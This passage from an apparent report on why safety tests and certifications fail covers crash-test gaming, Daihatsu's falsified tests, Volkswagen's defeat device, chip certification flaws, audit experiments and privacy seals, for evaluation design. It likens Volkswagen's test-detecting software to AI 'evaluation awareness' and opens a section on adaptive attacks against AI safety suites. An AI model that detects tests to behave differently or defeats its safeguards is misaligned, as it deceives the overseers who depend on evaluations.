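Some of the difference had innocent causes. The brackets that hold the steering wheel and pedals can stiffen the driver's side of any car, and the gaps for the Tucson and the CR-V were small enough to be normal variation between tests. IIHS had also encouraged makers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models quickly. Every car has a driver, while the passenger seat is often empty. But more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014, and a good driver-side grade did not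 show whether the passenger was equally protected.

A further check suggests that the gap arose because makers strengthened only the sides that were tested. IIHS crashed the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V in its older *moderate overlap* test, which involves 40 per cent of the car's width, and both did well enough for a good grade. Becky Mueller, who led the research, pointed out that countries where people drive on the left run that test on the other side of the car, so a maker selling worldwide has to protect both. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, and it tested only one side of the car. The RAV4 was weak on the other side in that type of crash.

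IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017 and made a good or acceptable grade a condition of its highest award for 2018. In IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017), the first group of cars did much better than the SUVs had, and none had a poor or marginal structure. Most of the remaining problems were with airbags. The Chevrolet Malibu and Volkswagen Passat earned only marginal grades because the passenger dummy's head slid off the airbag and hit the dashboard.

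Comparing midsize cars with small SUVs exaggerates the progress, since the two groups may have differed from the start. A later round of small SUVs is a fairer comparison, and five of the seven earned a good grade, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*. By 2023 nearly every car that IIHS tested had a good grade on both sides. Carmakers already knew how to protect passengers, and they did so once passenger protection was measured.

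### When every car passes

A test that every car passes gives manufacturers no reason to improve further. IIHS has replaced two of its older tests after every car began passing them. It first ran each new test on cars that had all earned the top grade on the old one.

| New test | Cars with a good grade in the older test | Cars with a good grade in the new test |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger-side small overlap (research tests, 2016) | 7 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
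| Heavier, faster side impact (2021) | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Frontal crash with a rear-seat dummy (2022) | 15 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

The side test needed replacing because the vehicles on the road had changed. The barrier in the 2003 version weighed 3,300 pounds and hit the car at 31 mph. The new one weighs 4,200 pounds, close to a modern midsize SUV, and travels at 37 mph. Energy rises with weight and the square of speed, so the new crash involves 82 per cent more energy. The new barrier also bends around the pillar between the front and rear doors, as the front of a real SUV does, and pushes in the doors on either side. Under the old test, a strong pillar was enough to do well. IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* (2021) reports that only eight of the 20 cars earned a good grade for structure, although all 20 had one under the old test.

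IIHS added a rear-seat test because manufacturers had improved airbags and belts in the front but had seldom done the same in the back, where the original frontal test had no dummy. In cars from 2007 onward, belted people in the rear had a 46 per cent higher risk of fatal injury than those in front, according to IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (2022). The new test kept the same speed and barrier but added a dummy the size of a 12-year-old behind the driver. Nine of the 15 cars tested were rated poor.

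The Mazda CX-5, the only small SUV with a good grade in the new side test, was one of the nine. The Ford Escape, by contrast, got a marginal grade for side impacts and a good one for the rear seat. As with the liveness algorithms that NIST tested, a top result against one danger did not reliably predict the result against another.

Some manufacturers again responded quickly. Michigan Public's *Back seats aren't as safe as they should be* (2026) gives the example of the Hyundai Sonata, which earned the lowest grade in 2023. Hyundai added rear belts that tighten at the start of a crash and then let out a little slack, and the 2025 model earned the highest grade. Other makers have been slower. When IIHS (2026) made a good rear-seat grade a condition of both its awards in March 2026, no minivan qualified for either.

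A new test can have its own faults. IIHS launched the rear-seat test with a scoring method that artificially favored cars whose shoulder belt sat high on the dummy. It had told manufacturers beforehand that it would change this, and it reported that after the change five cars went up a grade or more and eight went down. Launching early let manufacturers start work on better belts a year sooner, but some grades were misleading until the scoring changed.

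IIHS was also slow to update its tests. Every car it tested for side impacts in 2010 earned a good grade, but it did not introduce a tougher test until 2021. It spent part of that time adding other tests, and it could not have changed the rules every year because manufacturers need several years to redesign a car. Sometimes a test needs no replacement. IIHS stopped testing roof strength in 2022, after the government had adopted a similar standard (IIHS, 2025).

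### Daihatsu's altered test cars

Unlike the manufacturers discussed so far, Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary that makes small cars, tested cars that differed from the ones it sold. In April 2023 it admitted that employees had cut a notch in the inner door linings of cars for a side-collision test, so that the lining was less likely to break into sharp edges when the side airbag opened. The cars on sale had no notch. An informant had reported the practice, which affected about 88,000 cars, most of them Toyotas built for markets outside Japan.

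The next month Daihatsu admitted to a second deception, involving hybrid versions of the Daihatsu Rocky and Toyota Raize. The rules required a test in which the car slides sideways into a pole, once on each side. An official witnessed the left-side test. For the right side, Daihatsu was supposed to submit data from its own test, but it submitted the left-side data again.

An independent committee appointed by Daihatsu to investigate reported that December that it had identified 174 further irregularities in 25 kinds of test, affecting 64 models and three engines. The oldest dated from 1989, and the irregularities had become more frequent after 2014. Employees had made false statements in the paperwork in 143 cases, improperly altered the vehicle or the test in 28, and manipulated data in three. For some crash tests they had set off the airbags with a timer. Such a test can show whether an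 airbag cushions the dummy, but not whether the car's sensors will detect a crash and open the airbag in time.

The committee blamed very tight development schedules and managers' belief that a car would naturally pass its certification test on the first attempt. Engineers who expected a failure, or had no time for a second test, had few people they could ask for help. Daihatsu's own checks indicated that most of the cars would have met the standards anyway, though the doors of one model might not have unlocked after a side impact. The physical danger was therefore smaller than one would expect from the number of irregularities. But the certificates had little to do with the cars' safety, since nobody outside the company could have known before those checks that most of the cars would meet the standards.

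### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen cheated on American emissions tests with the same cars that it sold to the public. Regulators measured exhaust emissions in a laboratory, where a car runs on rollers and a driver follows a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed, but on the road they emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars in ordinary driving. Thompson, Carder and colleagues at the university published the results in May 2014. They put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them over set routes in California. The legal limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.07 grams per mile. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, depending on the route, and a Volkswagen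 Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW X5, generally stayed at or below the limit, so neither the equipment nor diesel engines in general could explain the Volkswagens' high emissions. Both Volkswagens met the standard in laboratory tests at the California Air Resources Board.

The researchers had shown that the two results differed, but not why. Volkswagen attributed the difference to technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began a recall meant to fix it. In May 2015 California officials tested the repaired cars by repeating one phase of the standard laboratory cycle many times, unlike in the normal procedure, and emissions rose as the test went on. The cars also still emitted too much on the road. The officials and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the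 company adequately explained the emissions. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed a *defeat device*, software that weakens the emissions controls outside the test.

According to the EPA's notice of violation that month, the software recognised a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When it detected a test, it ran the emissions controls fully. Otherwise it reduced their effect, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit. The notice covered about 480,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2015.

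Contag and colleagues later extracted the software from the engine computers and described how it worked in *How They Did It* (2017). It stored pairs of curves based on the official driving cycles. If *d(t)* is the distance the car has travelled after *t* seconds, the software checked whether

*L(t)* ≤ *d(t)* ≤ *U(t)*

where *L* and *U* are the lower and upper curves for a test. A car on the rollers stayed between them because the driver had to follow the published speeds. A car in traffic soon strayed outside, and the software then switched to its road settings. The precision that let one laboratory repeat another's test had also given Volkswagen an exact description of what to look for. Some AI models can likewise tell that they are being tested, an ability called *evaluation awareness*.

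### Which safeguard caught what

A changed test exposed the SUVs with weak passenger sides. Buying cars from dealers could not have exposed them, because those cars had the same weakness. At Daihatsu, an informant and then an internal inquiry, led by outsiders with access to staff and records, exposed the problems. Crashing a car from a dealer would probably have revealed some of them, such as the door lining, but not false paperwork for a car that would have passed.

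Volkswagen's customers and the regulators' laboratories had cars with the same software, so buying test cars from dealers would not have helped either. Road measurements exposed the gap between laboratory and road emissions, but Volkswagen explained it only after regulators varied the laboratory test and threatened to withhold approval. Road measurement works for emissions because a car produces them on every journey. Serious crashes are rare, so researchers must wait for enough of them to check a crash test against real outcomes. IIHS started its side-impact ratings in 2003, and eight years later Teoh and Lund published evidence that the ratings predicted driver deaths.

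## Certified chips and payment terminals

An obvious remedy for the weaknesses of a fixed test suite is to hire skilled attackers and let them try whatever they like. Laboratories have done this for more than 20 years with the chips in bank cards, passports and computers, under an international framework called the Common Criteria. Some evaluations of liveness detectors also use this framework.

### How an evaluation works

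The vendor writes a *security target*, a document that defines what the product protects and against which threats. This document is usually based on a *protection profile*, a ready-made set of requirements for one kind of product. An accredited private laboratory checks the product against the target, and a national body, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), certifies the product. More than thirty countries recognise the result, according to *SoK* (2026), a working evaluator's study of evaluation failures. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of certification at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more and the time it takes at months or even years.

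Because vendors write the target, they can leave out the most likely attacks. Janovsky and colleagues describe a network camera whose certification report stated that attackers had "no chance" of connecting a malicious device to the local network, so the evaluators probably never tested the camera's network connection. A version of Microsoft Windows was similarly certified on the assumption that nobody using the computer would be hostile.

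Certificates carry one of seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means the laboratory examined more evidence, but not necessarily that the product protects against more threats. A separate scale from 1 to 5, called AVA_VAN, grades the *vulnerability analysis*, in which the laboratory tries to break the product. Evaluators of secure chips can read the source code, which an outside attacker normally cannot do.

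When evaluators find an attack that works, they score the effort it takes, known as its *attack potential*. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) bases the score on factors such as time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it and equipment. Evaluators give points once for working out the attack and again for repeating it, then add the two totals. Here is an invented score for an attack on a chip:

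| Factor | Working out the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 | 3 |
| Expertise | 5 | 2 |
| Knowledge of the design | 4 | 0 |
| Access to chips | 2 | 3 |
| Equipment | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 11 |

The attack scores 31. Suppose a chip qualifies for a basic, middle or top grade if no working attack scores below 15, 25 or 35 points, respectively. If this is the easiest attack the laboratory can find, the chip earns the middle grade. Some AI testers use a similar measure, the expert hours needed to defeat a model's safeguards.

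If someone later publishes the chip's confidential design and the equipment becomes cheaper, the points for knowledge fall from 4 to 0 and those for equipment from 7 to 3, lowering the score to 23. The chip would then no longer earn the middle grade, even though it hasn't changed.

The chip's true resistance is the lowest score among all attacks that work. The laboratory knows only the lowest score among the attacks it found, which may be higher but can never be lower. Good evaluators narrow that gap, but a pass cannot show that they have closed it. There is reason to expect a gap with smartcards. CESTI LETI, an evaluation laboratory, explained that they needed their own scoring table because attack methods were changing extremely quickly and powerful attacks were not necessarily costly.

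### The payment terminals

Customers in British shops pay by card on terminals where they type a PIN. For *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) bought two widely used models online, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, for under $20 each. Visa had approved both. APACS, the British banks' trade association, had also approved the Ingenico after what it called a Common Criteria evaluation.

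Visa's rules gave a terminal four ways to qualify. For example, it could pass if planting a device to steal PINs would take more than ten hours or cost more than $25,000. The researchers captured card details and PINs from both terminals with simple tools, and with practice they could set up the attack in minutes. They concluded that neither terminal met any of the four conditions. For the BBC programme *Newsnight*, they also captured a journalist's details in a London shop, with the consent of the journalist and the shop's owner. A criminal with the same information could have made a counterfeit card and withdrawn cash.

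Both terminals protected the banks' own cryptographic keys fairly well but did much less to protect the customer's details, which passed unencrypted between card and terminal. The banks had saved perhaps $1 on each of 70 million cards by issuing a type that could not encrypt the PIN. When money went missing, the banks routinely accused customers of negligence or even complicity in the fraud, so the people who chose the security did not bear all the losses when it failed.

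The manufacturers chose and paid the laboratories, which Drimer and colleagues expected to favour lenient ones. Each laboratory first needed a licence from Visa or a national body, but the licensing agencies appeared never to have revoked one.

In November 2007 the researchers sent their findings to the organisations involved and asked for the evaluation reports. APACS refused to name the laboratory or the country that had licensed it, and said it knew of no credible evaluation process, in security or elsewhere, that published its reports. GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that also oversaw Common Criteria certification, replied that reports on certified products had to be public. But a laboratory had only "evaluated" the Ingenico, and no national body had "certified" it. GCHQ did not object to that use of the Common Criteria name. Visa and Ingenico did not answer the questions, and Verifone,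 which by then owned Dione, referred the researchers to the other organisations.

Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson report in *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities* that APACS would not withdraw its approval. APACS argued that tampering was harder than the researchers claimed, that criminals had simpler methods and that few terminals had been compromised. The researchers knew of two criminal cases in which defendants were accused of stealing eight-figure sums.

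The secrecy also makes it hard to tell what went wrong. The laboratory may have missed the attack, overestimated its difficulty or been lenient with a client. Drimer and colleagues doubted that any cheap, compact terminal could meet the requirements, so the laboratory may have had an impossible task. The case is therefore strong evidence that outsiders cannot rely on an evaluation when they cannot see the report or identify the laboratory, though it is only weak evidence about evaluators' skill.

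Drimer and colleagues proposed mandatory rewards for anyone who found a vulnerability in a certified product that the public had to rely on, set at $10,000 for EAL3 and $100,000 for EAL4. The certification body would pay the reward, so it would lose money when a laboratory it oversaw was careless. More than 200 kinds of terminal had been on sale in Europe, and theirs was the first published evaluation.

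### ROCA

In 2017 academic researchers announced a flaw, later called ROCA, in software that the German company Infineon supplied with its security chips. The software generated keys with a hidden structure, which could let an attacker work out a private key from the matching public one without physical access to the chip. According to CRoCS's *ROCA*, the finders' own page, products certified at EAL5 or above had contained the flaw since at least 2012.

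CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) reports that Estonia decided to update 760,000 identity cards. Estonians used these cards to vote online, among other things. One estimate put the cost of breaking a single card at €80,000, but cr.yp.to (2017) put it thousands of times lower. CERT-EU also reported a new method that could make the attack more than ten times as efficient in some cases, so a score based on the original method would soon have been out of date.

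Infineon pointed out that BSI had certified the function and that nobody had found a mathematical weakness during certification. In an Estonian talk that November, under the heading "Certified is not Secure", Ansper (2017) similarly said that certifiers had confirmed only that certain functions followed their specification, and that nobody at the time knew of any weakness in this way of generating keys. That is a fair defence of the individual evaluators, but it also means that their freedom to try new attacks had not protected customers from this one.

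The certificates did not make it easy to trace the flaw either. In June 2017 a memo to all EU member states named two affected products, but the Estonian card used a different certified chip with the same software. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before local elections. Janovsky and colleagues later built a tool that links certificates to known vulnerabilities and to one another. It connected 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found another 119 that referred to those 16. Even with the tool, tracing the flaw to the Estonian card required an expert's help.

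### EUCLEAK

In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024), of the French security company NinjaLab, described another flaw in Infineon's software. He showed that an attacker who borrowed a YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to websites, could extract a secret from it and make a copy that worked for one of the owner's accounts.

Roche estimates that the flaw went unnoticed through about 80 evaluations over more than 14 years, and the certificates he lists from 2010 to 2024 total 77. He calls them all "highest-level" evaluations, but one group of chips, used to secure computers, was evaluated at AVA_VAN 4 and the rest at AVA_VAN 5. The count is right only if every version of the software had the flaw. Roche demonstrated the full attack on two products and found strong signs of the same weakness in two more. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied that all its chips were affected.

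If each of the 77 evaluations had independently had a 4 per cent chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it would have been about 4 per cent. But they were not independent. Janovsky and colleagues note that the same laboratory usually carries out a product's later evaluations, so 77 certificates may represent far fewer fresh attempts. The public record is also biased against the laboratories, because outside researchers would not have reported a flaw that a laboratory found and Infineon fixed before selling the chip.

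Roche's account also contains evidence that the chips were hard to break. His project took two years, with long pauses, and he searched another part of the same calculation without success before he found this weakness. An attacker would have to take the YubiKey, open it, make measurements for a few minutes and return it without the owner noticing. The equipment cost about €10,000, not counting a better oscilloscope that he thought unnecessary. The attacker would also need the user's password if the website requires one. NinjaLab advises people to keep using affected keys because they still protect against *phishing*, in which a criminal tricks someone into revealing login details. Phishing is a much more likely danger for most users than someone secretly taking and opening their key.

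Repairing a chip is harder than finding a new attack on it. Roche told Infineon about the flaw in April 2024, and Infineon had a working patch by late July. But most chips already in use cannot receive the patch. Nor can YubiKeys with old firmware, which will stay vulnerable until their owners replace them. BSI has since issued new certificates for three security chips with updated software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*.

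### Evidence from thousands of certificates

Individual failures do not show how often certified products have flaws. Janovsky and colleagues examined 5,356 current and archived certificates and linked 362 (about 7 per cent) to at least one entry in the US National Vulnerability Database. The 7 per cent figure understates the problem, because their tool could match only 684 certificates to any product in the database. Of those 684, 53 per cent had a recorded vulnerability, but that figure may be too high, since a product is more likely to be in the database if someone has found a flaw in it.

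About 59 per cent of the vulnerabilities became public after the product's certification date. The other 41 per cent were already public, and the certificates do not state whether the vendor had fixed them. One vendor took three years after certification to fix three flaws that had been public beforehand.

The researchers also tested whether stricter evaluation was associated with fewer or less severe vulnerabilities. They used a rank correlation, which would be −1 if stricter evaluation always meant a better record and 0 if there were no relationship.

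| Measure of strictness | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |

Products that faced a stricter vulnerability analysis had almost as many known flaws as other products, but those flaws were less severe. Janovsky and colleagues call the relationship with severity strong, but the correlation is only −0.34. The evaluations may have removed the worst flaws. Vendors may also seek stricter analysis mainly for simple products, in which less can go wrong.

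These statistics leave out smartcards, which make up 32 per cent of all certificates according to *Chain of trust* (2024). The smartcard industry seldom reports flaws to the public database, and the researchers found only two distinct ones there. So the best systematic evidence does not cover the products that laboratories attack most intensively. Outsiders also cannot count the weaknesses that evaluators found and vendors fixed, because laboratories keep their results confidential. Evaluation plausibly removes many weaknesses, but the evidence for this is mostly indirect, such as the difficulty Roche had.

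### What the EU scheme changes

A certificate normally covers one fixed version of a product, so a vendor that discovers a flaw may have to choose between selling the certified version and selling a repaired one. Under the Common Criteria, vendors can make minor changes through a *maintenance update* without a full new evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues studied 25 updates to products with known vulnerabilities. In one, the vendor left a vulnerable feature in place and changed the instructions to keep it switched off. In several others, the vendor decided that the flaw was outside the certificate's scope and gave its reasons only in a confidential document.

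The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) created EUCC, the EU's own version of the Common Criteria. EUCC keeps the five AVA_VAN levels but adds rules for what happens after certification. A vendor can have its patching process assessed in advance and then apply patches under that process. National authorities monitor compliance.

EUCC also deals with unchanged products that become easier to attack, like the chip in the invented example. Under a 2025 amendment (EUR-Lex), a change in threats can lead to a new assessment. If the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the body should withdraw the certificate and may issue another with a different scope. Some national bodies already required regular checks. In Germany and the Netherlands, when one certified product contains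 another, the oldest certificate in the chain needs a new evaluation every 18 months.

Infineon's products are already being certified under the scheme. The sec-certs database lists an EUCC certificate from December 2025 for a chip family that Roche had suspected of containing the EUCLEAK flaw. It is too early to tell whether the new rules will reveal flaws sooner. They should at least make it harder for a certificate to stay valid after the evidence no longer supports it, though withdrawing a certificate does not fix a passport or login key that cannot be patched.

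These changes also leave it to the vendor to start the process. In Germany, a vendor or distributor, called the "sponsor", still has to request certification (BSI, 2025). None of the failures described here proves that a laboratory was lenient with a paying client, but experimental evidence from another kind of auditing shows how much the choice of auditor can matter.

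## A field experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on who should choose and pay the auditor comes from factory pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in which a random half of the factories could no longer choose or pay their own auditors.

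In 1995 farmers sued the Gujarat state government for failing to stop industry from dumping waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). (3ie, a non-profit that funds evaluations, helped pay for the experiment.) The Gujarat High Court then ordered the most polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and sent a report to the factory and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

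The system had several safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to renew their licence every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off anyone who filed a false report. But the board thought the reports too unreliable to use and gave them little more than a formal review. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

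### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 and 2010, 233 of them followed new rules and 240 stayed under the old ones. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant under the new rules and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool, regardless of the findings. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

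In the second year the researchers also paid for accuracy. For each pollutant they calculated

error = (auditor's reading − re-measured reading) ÷ standard deviation of the re-measured readings

and averaged the results into a score for each auditor. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

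Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants still under the old rules, without telling the auditors beforehand. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with a second team's measurements under both systems.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-measured readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
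| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

"Just below" means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. The last row is the share of readings that auditors reported as within the limit minus the share that the second team found within it. The new system cut false reports by about 80 per cent.

### The readings just below the limit

A boiler chimney in Gujarat could legally emit up to 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded this limit, but the second team found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between about 113 and 150 milligrams.

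Such *bunching* arises because the limit divides readings into passes and failures. If a plant emits 300 milligrams, false readings of 140 and 40 both earn a pass, but 40 is more likely to make an official suspicious, so the auditor writes 140. If the plant instead paid a charge for every milligram, 40 would save it more money than 140. Auditors would then have a reason to understate pollution at every level, so false readings would not pile up at a single value, and cheating that was just as bad might be much harder to detect.

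Honest readings can bunch at a limit too. The refrigerators in Houde's study clustered at the ENERGY STAR requirement because makers designed them to meet it, and a factory might likewise clean up just enough to comply. The government might also have set the limit at a level that most factories already met. In either case, the re-measured readings would have bunched as well, but they did not.

The second team also found more plants with very low pollution than the auditors had reported. Clients would have welcomed low readings, so auditors had no reason to hide them. Most likely, auditors reported figures just under the limit without measuring, because that cost less than going up the chimney to take a reading.

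### Emissions

About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, a research network to which the researchers belong, reports this as a 28 per cent fall. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

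The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Accurate audits changed behaviour at these plants because the board was likely to act on the results. It warned of closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

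The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the improvement in honesty. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and when the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimated fall shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine because the same plants had long records of violations. They also tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, but these figures depend on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does.

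### Which change mattered?

The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the factory. They had too few plants to test each part separately, and they expected the parts to depend on one another. Without re-measurement, auditors might have taken the higher pay and done no better work. Even with re-measurement, they would still have had a reason to please factories that might hire them again, unless they were assigned at random.

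Some comparisons help explain why auditing improved. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and their pass rate was 18 percentage points lower at plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come merely from recruiting more honest firms. Paying auditors for accuracy probably helped, because reported pollution jumped when it began, but auditors under the new rules had already reported higher readings in the first year. Tentative evidence suggests that re-measurement also helped. Auditors whose work had recently been checked at a plant under the old rules became more accurate at other such plants, where the factory still paid them.

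A reform in Italy comes closer to isolating the effect of who chooses the auditor. Mayors could choose their towns' budget auditors until 2011, when the government switched to random assignment. According to Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*, the rest of the reform package took effect at once, but each town kept its auditor until the auditor's term expired. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) used the different expiry dates to compare towns before and after the switch. Towns with randomly assigned auditors improved their budget surpluses and repaid more debt, mainly by raising more tax.

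The improvement was largest where auditors were most likely to have been under the mayor's influence. It was also larger where auditors had more expertise, so assigning auditors by lottery may achieve little if they are unqualified. Vannutelli measured towns' finances, not the accuracy of audit reports, but the two studies' findings are consistent.

### Adoption without the re-measurement

The Gujarat board approved the reforms in 2012 but needed the High Court's permission, which came only in 2015. Since then the board's software has assigned auditors at random across the state, and factories pay a fixed fee. But 3ie reports that as of 2019 the board had not introduced independent re-measurement. A former official said the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions. Money and staff may have been obstacles, and existing auditors may have resisted. The states of Odisha and Andhra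 Pradesh considered similar schemes but kept a system in which factories certify themselves.

Without re-measurement, the scheme produces no data to show whether auditors have stayed honest. Later evidence is mixed at best. *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report by India's Comptroller and Auditor General, describes a check of 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019, which found that air readings did not match the board's own inspections or continuous monitors. The audit reports were also not public. The sample was small and included refineries and power stations, whereas the experiment covered textile plants, and mismatched readings do not prove dishonesty. Meanwhile, the state had abolished 223 of the board's posts, although the number of permits the board oversaw had more than tripled since 2008.

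In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require environmental auditors to be assigned at random and leave their fees to later guidelines. But the rules also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", the company behind the project, among an auditor's duties. Unless the guidelines resolve this conflict, companies may still be able to choose some of their auditors.

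### Who wants an easy seal

Edelman found that websites with TRUSTe's privacy seal were less trustworthy than others. This is an example of *adverse selection*, in which the firms that take up an offer are disproportionately the bad ones. Suppose a seal costs $5,000. A famous retailer would gain only $2,000 in extra sales from it, because customers already trust the company, but a dubious shop would gain $20,000, so only the dubious shop applies. If the certifier also required the shop to stop selling customers' addresses, which earns it $30,000 a year, the shop wouldn't apply either.

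A seal should raise a customer's confidence only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

that is, if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one. In Edelman's data, 874 of 516,183 trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal (0.17 per cent), compared with 50 of 13,198 untrustworthy ones (0.38 per cent). A customer who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less on seeing the seal.

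TRUSTe's members may have run more complex sites, which could fail automated safety tests in more ways. To account for this, Edelman repeated the analysis using only sites that offered downloads or asked for an email address, and certified sites still did worse. BBBOnLine, which issued a competing seal, examined applicants more closely. Only three of the 287 BBBOnLine-certified sites in the sample, about 1 per cent, were untrustworthy, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. But BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications, had issued only 631 certificates, and later closed the programme to new applicants.

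TRUSTe had little financial reason to be strict, because a certifier that charges for each certificate earns nothing by rejecting an applicant (Edelman, 2006). It had revoked only two certificates in its first ten years, and had concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with TRUSTe, which had told the public that it rechecked every certified site each year. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and January 2013, and that it had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and not to misrepresent its certification process (final order in FTC 2015). The payment was less than $200 per alleged missed check, and a seal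 had cost up to $7,999 a year.

The FTC case concerned missed rechecks, not whether certified sites were worse than others, so it does not confirm Edelman's finding. It does weaken TRUSTe's 2006 reply to him, which described the company's processes as rigorous, because the missed checks began that year, according to the FTC.

### Does reputation keep certifiers honest?

Defenders of client-paid certification argue that a certifier depends on its reputation. If it passes bad products, buyers will stop trusting its mark and makers will stop paying for it, so future business should outweigh any one fee. The antivirus laboratories that revoked Qihoo's awards may have reasoned this way, since they lost Qihoo as a participant.

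Evidence from Gujarat gives some support to the argument. Some auditors did good work even under the old system, and Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *What Does Reputation Buy?* that these auditors appeared to earn more, though the estimates were imprecise. Their clients also received fewer costly penalties. But the researchers suggest that good auditors may have used their reputations to shield selected clients from the regulator's attention, a service a factory would pay for whether or not it was clean.

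A certifier's customer is the firm it examines, and that firm may prefer a certifier known for leniency. The people who rely on the certificate may also be slow to learn how reliable it is. Edelman found that 1.8 per cent of the sites TRUSTe certified in January 2000 were untrustworthy, rising to 3.4 per cent by January 2006. Later applicants could benefit from the good name that early members such as Microsoft had given the seal. The trend is only suggestive, because Edelman judged the earlier members by how their sites behaved years later.

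Repeat business can worsen the conflict of interest. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Rating agencies are few and well known, so concern for their reputation should have restrained them as much as anyone.

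Whether reputation works depends on the chance of exposure. Let *F* be what a certifier gains by passing a bad client, *V* the future profit it would lose if people found out, and *q* the chance that they do. Passing the client is a bad bargain only if

*qV* > *F*

Under Gujarat's old system, *q* was close to zero because almost nobody repeated the measurements. Re-measuring only some of the plants would raise *q* directly. If an auditor invented the readings at 15 plants and each had an independent 20 per cent chance of a second visit, the chance that at least one would be revisited is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96 per cent. Insurers are a possible alternative to client-paid verification, including for AI, because they lose money on claims even if the public never learns who approved the product.

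## AI safety tests against attackers who adapt

An honest auditor can still run a poor test, and a second auditor who repeats it will get the same misleading result. AI researchers have measured how misleading a fixed test suite can be by running it against a safeguard and then testing the same safeguard with adaptive attackers.

### How a safety suite works

A safety suite usually consists of prompts or tasks, a grader that judges each response, and a failure rate. One example is AILuminate, a chatbot test from MLCommons, a non-profit whose board includes companies and academics. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version.

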